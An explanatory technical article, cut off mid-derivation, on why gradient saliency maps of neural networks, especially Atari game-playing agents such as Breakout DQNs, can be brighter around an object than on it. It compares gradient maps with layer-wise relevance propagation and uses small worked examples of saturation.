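# Why gradient saliency maps can highlight the area around an object and not the object itself

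## What a gradient saliency map measures

A gradient saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change to that pixel would change a neural network's output. The map can be brighter around an object than on it, even when the network depends on that object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found this in software agents that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agents clearly tracked the ball, but the bright part of their gradient maps moved with the ball without settling on it. Part of the reason is how the map is defined, which is not specific to games.

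### From a network's output to a picture

A neural network that takes images is a function f. Its input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one per pixel for a greyscale image or three per pixel for a colour image. Its output is a number, such as the score for the label "rooster" or an estimate of the points still to be scored in a game. Most networks have several outputs, so whoever makes the map has to choose one.

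The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of that output in the direction of a single pixel. Nudge pixel i by a tiny amount, hold every other pixel still, and divide the change in the output by the size of the nudge; the derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the nudge shrinks. In practice nobody nudges the pixels one by one. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that also serves to train networks, yields the derivatives for all the pixels in one backward pass, so the map is very cheap to make. The score of a pixel is then the size of its derivative:

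Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel that would raise the output if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Some papers square the derivative instead. If a pixel has several input numbers, their derivatives must also be combined into one score. For colour photographs, a common choice is the largest of the three channels' absolute values. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, over the input channels, which for an Atari agent are successive frames of the game. The method is called sensitivity analysis, and the map is also called a Jacobian saliency map or a sensitivity heatmap.

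Using gradients to explain single decisions goes back at least to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009). For a classifier that outputs a probability p(x), they defined the explanation of its decision about a data point as the gradient of p at that point. They wrote that these gradients characterise how a data point has to move for its predicted label to change. In one of their examples, a classifier used measurements of iris flowers to tell the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. The explanation vectors for both of the others pointed towards *versicolor*, but from opposite sides, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones.

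Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also interpreted the derivative as sensitivity, so a large value marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the score. They added, "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image." The Breakout maps are a counterexample to that expectation.

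Simonyan and colleagues tested the saliency map in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants have to draw a box around the object. They used the pixels in the top 5% of the map to model the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% to model the background. A colour segmentation program then grew a region from these pixels, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained on labels that named the objects but didn't give their positions, and it beat the 50.0% of the group's own fully supervised entry a year earlier. So the brightest pixels do tend to fall on or near the object in photographs. But the segmentation step, which they added because the map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, also tolerates errors in the map, since it needs only a fair sample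 of the object's colours. An error of a few pixels matters little when the object is a dog that fills half the photograph, but in Breakout the ball is so small that the same error can put the bright patch entirely outside it.

Researchers first used the method on photographs and later applied it to game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical survey of how researchers use saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning, credits this step to Wang and colleagues, who in 2016 took the derivatives of an agent's outputs with respect to its stack of input images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues called this method, known as Jacobian saliency, the primary visualisation tool for such agents, but thought its quality generally poor.

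### Sensitivity and presence

What a gradient can explain follows from the formula that makes it useful. Let δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) be a small change to the image. Then, to first order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The formula predicts the output for an image slightly different from the present one. The present output, f(x), appears on the right-hand side as a single term that isn't divided among the pixels. Each derivative is multiplied by a hypothetical change, δᵢ, so if every δᵢ is zero, the gradient drops out of the formula. The gradient is therefore a good guide to what would change the output, but it doesn't explain what produced it.

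Simonyan and colleagues came to their map by this same formula. They began with a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, and remarked that the size of a weight wᵢ defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but the first-order formula makes it approximately so in the neighbourhood of one image, with the derivatives in the place of the weights. The approximation is sound. The remark about the linear model is where two meanings of "importance" come apart, and three pixels are enough to show it. Take f(x) = 10x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

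| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Score on the gradient map | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (black) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (white) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 (grey) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The output is 2.5, and pixel 1 contributes nothing to it because its value is 0. Pixel 1 is still by far the brightest spot on the map, because raising its value to 0.1 would raise the output to 3.5. This model's map is the same for every image, including an entirely black one with an output of zero. In a deep network, the derivatives vary from image to image because different inputs activate different internal units, but a pixel's score is still its local weight, which is not multiplied by the pixel's value.

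The last column depends on the convention that black means no signal. Measured against a white image instead, pixel 1 contributes −10 and pixel 2 contributes nothing. Any measure of contribution needs a baseline, a reference image to measure from, whereas the gradient needs none. For Breakout, black is at least a natural choice, because the game's background is black and the network of Lapuschkin and colleagues received black as 0. A dark pixel beside the ball is then like pixel 1. It contributes nothing when measured against black, but its derivative can still be large.

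Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same point with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an additional dollar would add more to the total in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the derivative measures the effect of an additional dollar, while the derivative times the input measures the contribution of the money already invested. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a local attribution and the product a global one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the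 terms the other way round, with "global" for the coefficient alone and "local" for the coefficient times the input.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Its gradient map shows what makes an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. They show that if each pixel's score is its squared derivative, the scores sum to the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖². In the three-pixel model that sum is 100 + 4 + 1 = 105, which measures how steep the function is and not its output of 2.5. A squared gradient map therefore divides the steepness among the pixels. On their account, a feature is relevant to the output only if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the rival method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the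 same agents, divides up the output.

### The rooster behind the flowers

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers. The classifier labels the image correctly, based on the rooster's red comb and wattle. They argue that a sensitivity heatmap would nevertheless highlight the flowers, which are not evidence of a rooster. Changing those pixels in the right way would reconstruct the hidden parts of the bird, which would most probably raise the score for "rooster".

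The same reasoning is easy to apply to Breakout, where the dark pixels around the ball correspond to the flowers. However, Samek and colleagues offer the rooster example as an argument about what such a heatmap would mark, not as a measurement. The example also stretches the mathematics a little. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, but uncovering a rooster would require large changes to hundreds of pixels at once, far outside the range where the first-order formula is reliable. The example works only if the slope at the flower pixels is already steep before any feather has appeared. That is plausible for a network that responds to fragments of plumage and outline, but it is an extra assumption.

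The same paper does include measured maps that support this. GoogleNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled one photograph "volcano", but sensitivity analysis gave large scores to areas of plain sky, which is hardly evidence for a volcano.

Greydanus and colleagues raise a problem with the simple reading of the rooster example. The gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including changes that correspond to nothing in the world, and a step along it tends to lead away from realistic images. The steepest way to raise the score for "rooster" may be to add a faint speckle that no person would recognise as part of a bird. Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes to an image computed to disrupt a network's output, as a practical use of local attributions. A bright region on a gradient map may therefore be a place where more of the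 object would affect the score, as with the flowers, or where some meaningless pattern would, and brightness alone does not distinguish the two.

### What an Atari agent computes from the screen

The agents in the Breakout study were deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking action a in the state s. Training relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which the true values must satisfy:

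Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward for the action, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent plays, stores what happened, and adjusts its weights to bring the left side closer to the right. At test time it takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that in the set-up of Lapuschkin and colleagues it takes a random action 10% of the time.

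The state is a stack of the four most recent preprocessed frames. A raw Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, which preprocessing converts to a greyscale image of 84 by 84. The network receives several frames because a single one shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several frames let the network infer motion and an approximate velocity without any separate memory. The input is a block of 4 × 84 × 84 numbers, 28,224 in all, each between 0 for black and 1 for white.

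Three convolutional layers process this block, each sliding a set of small filters across its input and recording how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames and moving in steps of 4 pixels. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move in steps of 2, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move one position at a time. A fully connected layer of 512 units follows, and then an output layer with one unit for each action, which in Breakout means left, right, fire and do nothing. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, chose this output design, which yields all the Q-values in one forward pass. Some earlier systems took the action as part of the input.

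To make a gradient map of such an agent, we differentiate one of these outputs with respect to the 28,224 inputs. If the derivative at some pixel of the latest frame is 3, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 would raise the predicted reward by about 0.03. But the printed map has only 84 × 84 positions, and taking a norm over the four frames combines the present and the recent past in one image. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) normally avoids this by showing the gradient for the last frame only.

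The choice of output also matters, because a Q-value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) say in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that any evaluation of such maps should take this ambiguity into account. In Breakout, the Q-value mostly reflects how good the situation is. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a fully trained agent's four Q-values lie close together except when a falling ball is low enough to need a response. The gradient of the Q-value for "left" therefore largely shows what would make the game go better or worse regardless of the agent's next action. The gradient of the difference between the Q-values for "left" and "right" would better explain why the agent went left and not right.

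An actor-critic agent has two outputs, each with its own gradient saliency map. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs a single estimate of future reward.

Papers on these agents often describe a saliency map as showing what the agent "attends to". Greydanus and colleagues write that their Pong agent attends to very little besides its own paddle, based on maps they made by blurring one patch of the frame at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues plot their networks' "attention" to the ball and the paddle, by which they mean relevance scores. In both cases, the word means that a saliency map is bright there, and what the brightness measures depends on the kind of map. It does not refer to the attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This loose usage can matter because researchers use saliency maps as evidence for claims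 about agents' behaviour. Among 90 papers, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* counted 46 such claims, from 11 of the papers. If the map is a gradient map, "the agent attends to the area around the ball" means that a slight change of brightness in that area would move the chosen output more than an equal change on the ball would.

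## What was found when Atari agents' gradient maps were measured

The claim that an Atari agent's gradient map is brighter beside the ball than on it comes from a single comparison in the appendix of a paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They first made relevance maps of agents learning Breakout, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a Q-value backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. They then repeated the analysis with gradient maps of the same networks. The main text of the March 2019 journal version includes the relevance curves but not the gradient maps, which are in the supplement.

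### The Breakout experiment

The group trained a DQN on Breakout six times. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates, and the group saved a copy of the network at the end of every epoch. This produced 1,200 networks, whose skill ranged from near-beginner to expert level.

All of these networks received the same frames. A fully trained network played for 2,000 frames, and the researchers kept 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it. They did not use frames from each network's own games because a network early in training is unlikely to dig a tunnel through the wall, and the measurement requires a tunnel. As a result, the early networks' maps come partly from situations those networks would hardly ever have reached.

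On each map they added up the scores in three regions:

- **Ball:** a rectangle around the ball with two extra pixels on every side, counted only while the ball is below the bricks.
- **Paddle:** a rectangle with the same padding, counted only when it does not overlap the ball's rectangle.
- **Tunnel:** those pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall from which the agent has cleared the bricks.

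A raw sum would favour large objects, so they converted each sum into a relative score:

r = (saliency on object / total saliency in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

The ratio r is the average score of a pixel on the object divided by the average score of a pixel in the whole frame. An object with r = 1 is no brighter than the frame's average. If a rectangle of 36 pixels in a frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 receives 10% of the saliency, then r = 0.10 × 7,056 / 36 = 19.6, so its pixels are on average almost twenty times as bright as the frame's. Dividing by the total saliency also removes the overall scale of the map. Otherwise, every object would seem to gain importance during training, because better-trained networks predict higher Q-values and therefore have higher relevance scores.

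### Relevance maps and gradient maps side by side

In the relevance maps, the ball stands out first, before the networks can play even moderately well, and the paddle stands out a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to the difficulty of the learning problem, because the ball's position and direction directly affect whether a point or a loss is coming, whereas the paddle affects the score only many frames later. The tunnel stands out last. They date the first attempts at tunnel-building to roughly epoch 40 in the text and the rise in the tunnel's relevance to epoch 50 in the plot's caption. The tunnel's relevance climbs until about epoch 80 and then stays nearly flat.

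| | Relevance maps (LRP) | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Relevance concentrates on the ball | Saliency follows the ball's general area, with more around the ball than on it |
| Tunnel | Relative relevance rises from about epoch 40 to 50 | No response in any of the six runs |
| Change of strategy in training | Visible in the tunnel's curve | Not visible |
| Ball's path during a game | A clear zigzag | Recognisable but blurred |

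The last row comes from a different kind of picture. The researchers summed each map along its rows, which reduces a frame to a single column of numbers, and placed the columns for successive frames side by side. The bouncing ball then appears as a zigzag line. Gradient maps produce the same line, only wider and fainter, so they do contain information about where the ball is, and its approximate height can be read from either picture.

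Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret the peaks near the ball as the places where the ball would have to be to change the predicted Q-value most steeply. This is the same argument as the one about the rooster behind the flowers, applied to a game. They report no experiment in which they moved the ball to those places and recorded the Q-value.

A cleared tunnel consists of black pixels, but that alone cannot explain why the gradient map shows no response there, because most of the area around the ball is also black and has a large gradient. Blackness does affect the relevance maps. The propagation rule that the group used in the upper layers would give no relevance to a black input pixel, whose value is 0. For the lowest layer, they switched to a rule that divides relevance according to the squared weights, whatever the pixel's brightness, so that dark pixels could receive some. Without that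 switch, the tunnel would have been blank on both kinds of map. The table therefore shows a real difference, but only between the gradient and this particular version of LRP.

Some evidence suggests that the tunnel's relevance curve reflects the agent's strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a smaller network with one fully connected layer instead of two. It learned to follow the ball but returned it only three times out of four, and the tunnel never became prominent on its relevance maps. However, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that moving a Breakout tunnel sideways did not move the bright patch with it. A bright tunnel on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that an agent aims at tunnels, and the blank tunnel on the gradient map is no stronger evidence that it doesn't.

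### What the ball's rectangle hides

The plotted curves cannot support the observation that saliency falls around the ball and not on it, because the score r does not distinguish between the two. For a ball of 2 by 2 pixels with two pixels of padding on every side, the rectangle measures 6 by 6, so 32 of its 36 pixels are background. If all the saliency in the frame lay on the ball's 4 pixels, r would be 7,056 / 36 = 196. It would also be 196 if all the saliency lay in the 32 background pixels.

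Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the difference by watching the maps during play. A supplementary video shows the game beside both kinds of map, and *Description of Supplementary Files* describes the sensitivity maps as noisy and hard to interpret, and the LRP maps as distinctly highlighting the ball, the tunnel and the paddle. The paper does not include a second measurement comparing the area within a tight outline of the ball with the rim alone, so how much brighter the surroundings are than the ball remains unknown even for these networks.

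Each gradient map merges four frames, and a moving ball is in a different place in each frame. Some of the brightness around the ball's current position could therefore lie on its earlier positions. The relevance maps also merge the frames, by adding them up, so merging alone cannot explain why the two methods differ. It could still account for part of the blur in both.

The gradient comparison also covers only one game and one architecture. The group made relevance curves for DQNs with three network designs and three sizes of replay memory (the store of past play from which a DQN learns), but computed gradient maps only for the standard network.

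### Gradients in the last frame only

Rosynski and colleagues provide a partial check on both points, because they normally show the gradient for the latest frame alone and examined actor-critic agents as well as DQNs. They laid the maps over frames of Breakout and of Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots fish, collects divers and must surface for oxygen. They judged the results by eye. They counted a highlight as stable if it was visible on most frames of a video, and as unstable if it appeared no more often than every fourth or fifth frame.

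Plain gradients did badly in both games. They contained a lot of noise, often mixed in with the features that mattered, and Rosynski and colleagues thought them very poorly suited to finding faults in an agent. For one actor-critic agent in Breakout, the actor's gradients were too small to see until the researchers multiplied them by 250. The critic's gradients were visible, and the figure caption describes them as "some arbitrary gradients around the ball". The same pattern therefore appeared independently in a different type of agent, without four frames merged into one, which suggests that merging is not the whole cause. However, the only evidence is the figure and its caption, and "arbitrary" sounds more like scatter than an orderly ring of places where the ball ought to be.

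The same paper includes maps of the earlier frames in the stack, made with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. In the map for the previous frame, the ball's old position had positive values, and the area around its current position had negative values. Merging the frames with a norm would remove the signs and make both areas bright. This makes it quite likely that the older frames contributed to the Lapuschkin maps, but it doesn't settle the question, because guided backpropagation is not the plain gradient.

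The two groups reported different results for the tunnel, but they examined different regions. On the plain gradient map of their Breakout DQN, Rosynski and colleagues circled by eye the area at the wall where the ball would break through, and took it as a sign that the agent had begun to learn where breaking through would earn points. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only pixels in the outermost columns whose bricks were already gone, and found no gradient there in any run. A network's Q-value may be sensitive to the last remaining bricks and insensitive to a hole that is already open. Rosynski's DQN also differed from Lapuschkin's network in having two separate streams, one for the value of the situation and one for the advantage of each action. I would not conclude from one definition of "tunnel" that gradient maps generally leave the tunnel blank.

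Guided backpropagation gave the steadiest highlights of the methods Rosynski and colleagues tried, and it marked the ball in Breakout well. But it put only weak values on the paddle, even for a well-trained agent. In Seaquest it marked the submarine strongly, although that agent had learned its game less well. A high-scoring Breakout agent has to move the paddle under the ball, which it could hardly do without using the paddle's position, so the weak values are a poor measure of how much the paddle mattered.

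A steady highlight can still be wrong. Earlier work on photographs had found that guided backpropagation changes little when random weights replace a network's learned ones, which suggests that it partly redraws the edges in the image. Rosynski and colleagues reject this for game-playing agents because their maps looked different for well-trained and badly trained agents.

### Shares of saliency in Pong

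Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied a larger number of agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To control the rewards, they built their own Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One version has a single ball, another adds a second ball that earns nothing, and in a third the agent also scores by hitting the second ball. They trained 50 actor-critic agents on each version and labelled the pixels of the balls, the paddles and the two score displays, counting everything else as background.

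They then measured what share of each map fell on the background, using four methods: the plain gradient, LRP, perturbation maps, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several copies of an image with random noise added. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps all had more than 60% of their saliency on the background. LRP had the largest share on the objects. Perturbation maps don't use derivatives, so a large background share is not unique to gradients.

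Beylier and colleagues start from the 512 units of the network's last hidden layer, not from the output for an action, so their gradients are not quite the quantity that Lapuschkin and colleagues measured. In the LRP version, they select the smallest set of units that together carry 90% of the relevance, make a map for each unit, and combine the maps, weighted by relevance. They average the result over 50 fixed inputs. This procedure makes it possible to compare agents with different kinds of output, but a hidden unit can respond to things that hardly affect the final choice.

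A map that puts over 60% of its saliency on the background can still favor the objects if they fill little of the frame. Beylier and colleagues add up the shares without correcting for area. Suppose the objects fill 3% of the frame and receive 40% of the saliency. A map with no preference would put 97% of its saliency on the background, but this one puts only 60% there. The objects' relative score is 0.40 / 0.03, or about 13 times the average, and the background's is 0.60 / 0.97, or about 0.6 times the average. A pixel on an object is therefore, on average, more than twenty times as bright as a background pixel.

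The share also doesn't show where in the background the saliency lies. In a frame of 7,056 pixels, the 60% that falls outside the objects could be speckled faintly over the whole background or concentrated in a narrow rim of 400 pixels around the objects. In the rim, its density would be nearly 11 times the frame's average, close to the density on the objects. Only the rim would match what Lapuschkin and colleagues described in Breakout. The ranking of the four methods still holds, because the objects cover the same area in every method's map.

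Beylier and colleagues found evidence that an object's area affects how much relevance it receives. When they doubled the size of the ball and left the paddles unchanged, the ball received a substantially larger share of the relevance before any training. An untrained agent has no strategy, so the increase must come from the larger ball and the way the method responds to it. The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect of object size is a measurement bias. Their maps used LRP, so gradient maps are not the only ones that need an area correction.

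### Where the methods agree

Different saliency methods give different absolute shares but mostly show the same changes over training. Beylier and colleagues followed agents trained on Breakout with four algorithms: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of future rewards, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Early in training, the share for the bricks and the score display fell in all four kinds of agent, while the share for the ball and paddle rose. Later, on the LRP maps, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO.

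With five agents per algorithm, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps all reproduced the early trend and the larger share for the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents. A large share for the brick wall means little on its own because the wall is large, but its area is the same for every algorithm and so cannot explain why one kind of agent has three times the share of another. Comparing the same object between agents, or between stages of training, is therefore safer than comparing two objects on one map. Recolouring the bricks also hurt DQN and QR-DQN agents badly and the others hardly at all, which is evidence for the difference that does not depend on the maps.

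In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues also compared a fixed set of inputs with inputs generated afresh at each stage. The overall development and the final reliance on bricks were the same in both cases, which makes it less likely that the older study's use of fixed frames distorted its results.

The methods agreed less on the details. In custom Pong, all four favoured the ball that earned the relevant reward, but LRP separated the two balls most clearly. In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did for PPO and A2C agents. Beylier and colleagues suspect that noise from the ball or the score display spills into the bricks and that averaging then amplifies it. In Pong, the other three methods gave the agent's own score display a larger share of the saliency than LRP did. They propose that saliency from the paddle lands on the display when the paddle is near the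 top of the screen.

If that is right, saliency in an imprecise map can spill onto an object next to the one the agent uses, as well as onto empty background. A table of saliency shares will then list the neighbouring object as important. Beylier and colleagues offer this as a possible interpretation but did not test it. One test would be to move the score display away from the paddle's path.

One comparison used a simulated task in which a muscle-driven arm presses coloured buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons had more relevance on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. The gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test on them was inconclusive.

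### Measurements on robots and on the console itself

*STAR* (2026) applies a similar measurement to vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It measures how much of the input gradient falls inside the region of the object that the task is about. Sensitivity to that object declines in the later layers, near the output that drives the robot. To counter this, the paper proposes carrying some of the earlier layers' processing forward into the later ones without retraining. In simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 30.3% to 36.0%.

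The improvement is some evidence that the decline affects performance, but it doesn't show that the original model had stopped using the object. That model already picked up a drinks can in 65% of trials, which it could hardly have done without using the part of the image that showed the can. As in Pong, a model can depend heavily on an object even when only a small share of the gradient falls on it.

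All these comparisons lack an independent record of what the network used. Beylier and colleagues take LRP's higher share on the objects as support for choosing it, which is reasonable if the agents rely on the objects and little else. But a method that highlighted every object would pass the same test. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, regard this as the general difficulty with explaining deep networks, since a map can look convincing but be wrong, and nobody has the ground truth to check it against.

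Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can flow through. Its screens exactly match those of the reference emulator on all 64 supported games, and every step of its working is known. The joystick certainly moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the console works through hard switches. To get a useful gradient, they had to substitute smooth approximations in the backward pass. This result concerns the console and not an agent playing on it, but it shows that a gradient can be zero even when the output is known to depend on the input.

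## Why the gradient can be zero on an object the network uses

A network's output can depend heavily on whether an object is on the screen even when small changes to the object's pixels don't affect it. The gradient at those pixels is then zero, so they are dark on the gradient map. This can happen in two ways. The object may already be so bright that extra brightness has no effect, which is called saturation. Or the output may depend on the object's position, which extra brightness at its centre does not change. The example networks below are small enough to work out by hand, with seven pixels each. They are untrained, so they show what a network can do but are not findings about Atari agents.

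### Saturation on seven pixels

Take a black row of seven pixels with a ball of brightness 1 at pixel 4. Each pixel has its own detector,

dᵢ = min(1, 2xᵢ)

which rises with the pixel's brightness until xᵢ = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The output adds up the detectors, with more weight for those further right:

Q = Σᵢ i · dᵢ

Only detector 4 responds, so Q = 4. Without the ball, Q would be 0. At an empty pixel i, the detector has a slope of 2, so the derivative of Q is 2i. At pixel 4, the detector is on its flat part, so the derivative is 0.

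| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The map is dark at the one pixel that produces the output and bright everywhere else. Without a ball, the gradient at pixel 4 would be 8 and the rest of the map would be the same, so the ball shows up only as a dark pixel. The dark pixel moves with the ball, so a viewer could track the ball on this map even though the map is never bright at the ball's position.

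The units in a DQN have no such ceiling. They are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z and keep rising as z grows. But a single ReLU can be used to build a ceiling, because min(1, 2x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x). The ReLU in this formula is active when the pixel is dark, and the ball switches it off. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 at a ReLU whose input is positive and by 0 at any other, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains. The ball therefore affects the output by switching off the ReLU, but no gradient can pass through the ReLU once it is off.

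*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a smaller example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero. The paper counts this as a violation of sensitivity, the basic requirement that a feature receive a non-zero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still includes sensitivity among the axioms it uses to compare methods.

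Saturation can also involve several pixels at once. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and both inputs are 1. Both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input is sufficient. The pixels that make up a ball could be redundant in the same way. Guided backpropagation, the variant that gave the steadiest highlights in Breakout, does not solve the problem, since it also stops at inactive units. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already warned that such variants can mislead where the local gradient is zero.

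### Testing the "where the ball should be" explanation

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the peaks mark where the ball would cause the "steepest change" in the Q-value. This is easy to check in the seven-pixel network, because a single ball at pixel j gives Q = j. The table compares the true effect of moving the ball away from pixel 4 with the first-order prediction from the gradient.

| Ball moved to pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
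|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in Q | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Change predicted by the gradient | +2 | +4 | +6 | +10 | +12 | +14 |

The map puts the places in the right order, and its brightest pixel, pixel 7, is the best place for the ball. But the sizes are wrong, and to the left of the ball the sign is wrong too. If "steepest change" includes changes for the worse, pixel 1 should be as bright as pixel 7, but it is the dimmest of the empty pixels.

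The errors arise because moving an object means erasing it in one place and drawing it in another. Drawing a ball at pixel 7 adds 7 to Q, but the gradient predicts 14, as if the detector kept responding to increases in brightness above 0.5. Erasing the ball at pixel 4 removes 4, but the gradient predicts no loss, as if the detector stayed saturated down to black. The true change in Q is therefore 7 − 4 = 3, while the predicted change is 14 − 0 = 14.

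The derivative at pixel 7 describes only the start of the first edit, in which a faint second ball appears while the first stays where it is. No single pixel's derivative describes moving the ball. The bright pixels on this map show where a second ball would add to the output, not where the only ball should be.

The example also doesn't match the Breakout maps in where it is brightest. Its brightest pixel is at the far end of the row, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues describe peaks close to the ball. Saturation can explain why the ball is dark, but something else must explain why the brightness is concentrated around it.

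### Saturation in trained networks

The best evidence that saturation occurs in real vision networks comes from *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). They took thirty randomly chosen photographs that GoogleNet had classified, multiplied every pixel by α, and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). In every photograph, the score for the top label levelled off before α reached 1, and in most it did so at around 0.2, when the image had a fifth of its original brightness.

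Part of this could come from the softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, because a probability cannot rise above 1. But the raw scores and the responses of the intermediate layers levelled off too.

One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels on the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network used those areas, the researchers blacked them out. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the new gradient map was still brightest outside the camera. They then made gradient maps of dimmed versions of the photograph. In the dimmest versions, where α was low, the brightest pixels on the map were on the camera. As α increased, the region above the camera gained importance. Only the brightness of the photograph changed, which makes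 saturation a convincing explanation for this image.

The camera is an unusually strong example of displacement. Over 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, the share of the saliency map inside the box averaged only 8.4 percentage points lower for the plain gradient than for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over the whole range of α.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in three networks on 2,500 photographs. The table gives the average α at which the raw score had completed 90% of its rise. It also gives the cosine similarity between the attributions that accumulate before and after that point, where 1 would mean that the two maps have the same pattern.

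| Network | α at 90% of the rise | Similarity of the maps before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

So the gradient at the finished photograph, where α = 1, comes from a stretch in which the output has almost stopped changing, and its pattern is quite different from the one where the score was rising. Miglani and colleagues also tested the two sets of maps by removing pixels in the order each map ranked them. The ranking from the flat stretch was a much poorer guide to which pixels mattered. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concludes that gradients from the saturated region are of low quality.

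But the gradients in the flat stretch were not zero. Miglani and colleagues found that they stayed well above it, and because the flat stretch was long, it contributed more to the total than the steep one. This is less odd than it sounds. By the chain rule, the slope of the score along the path from black to the image is

df/dα = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

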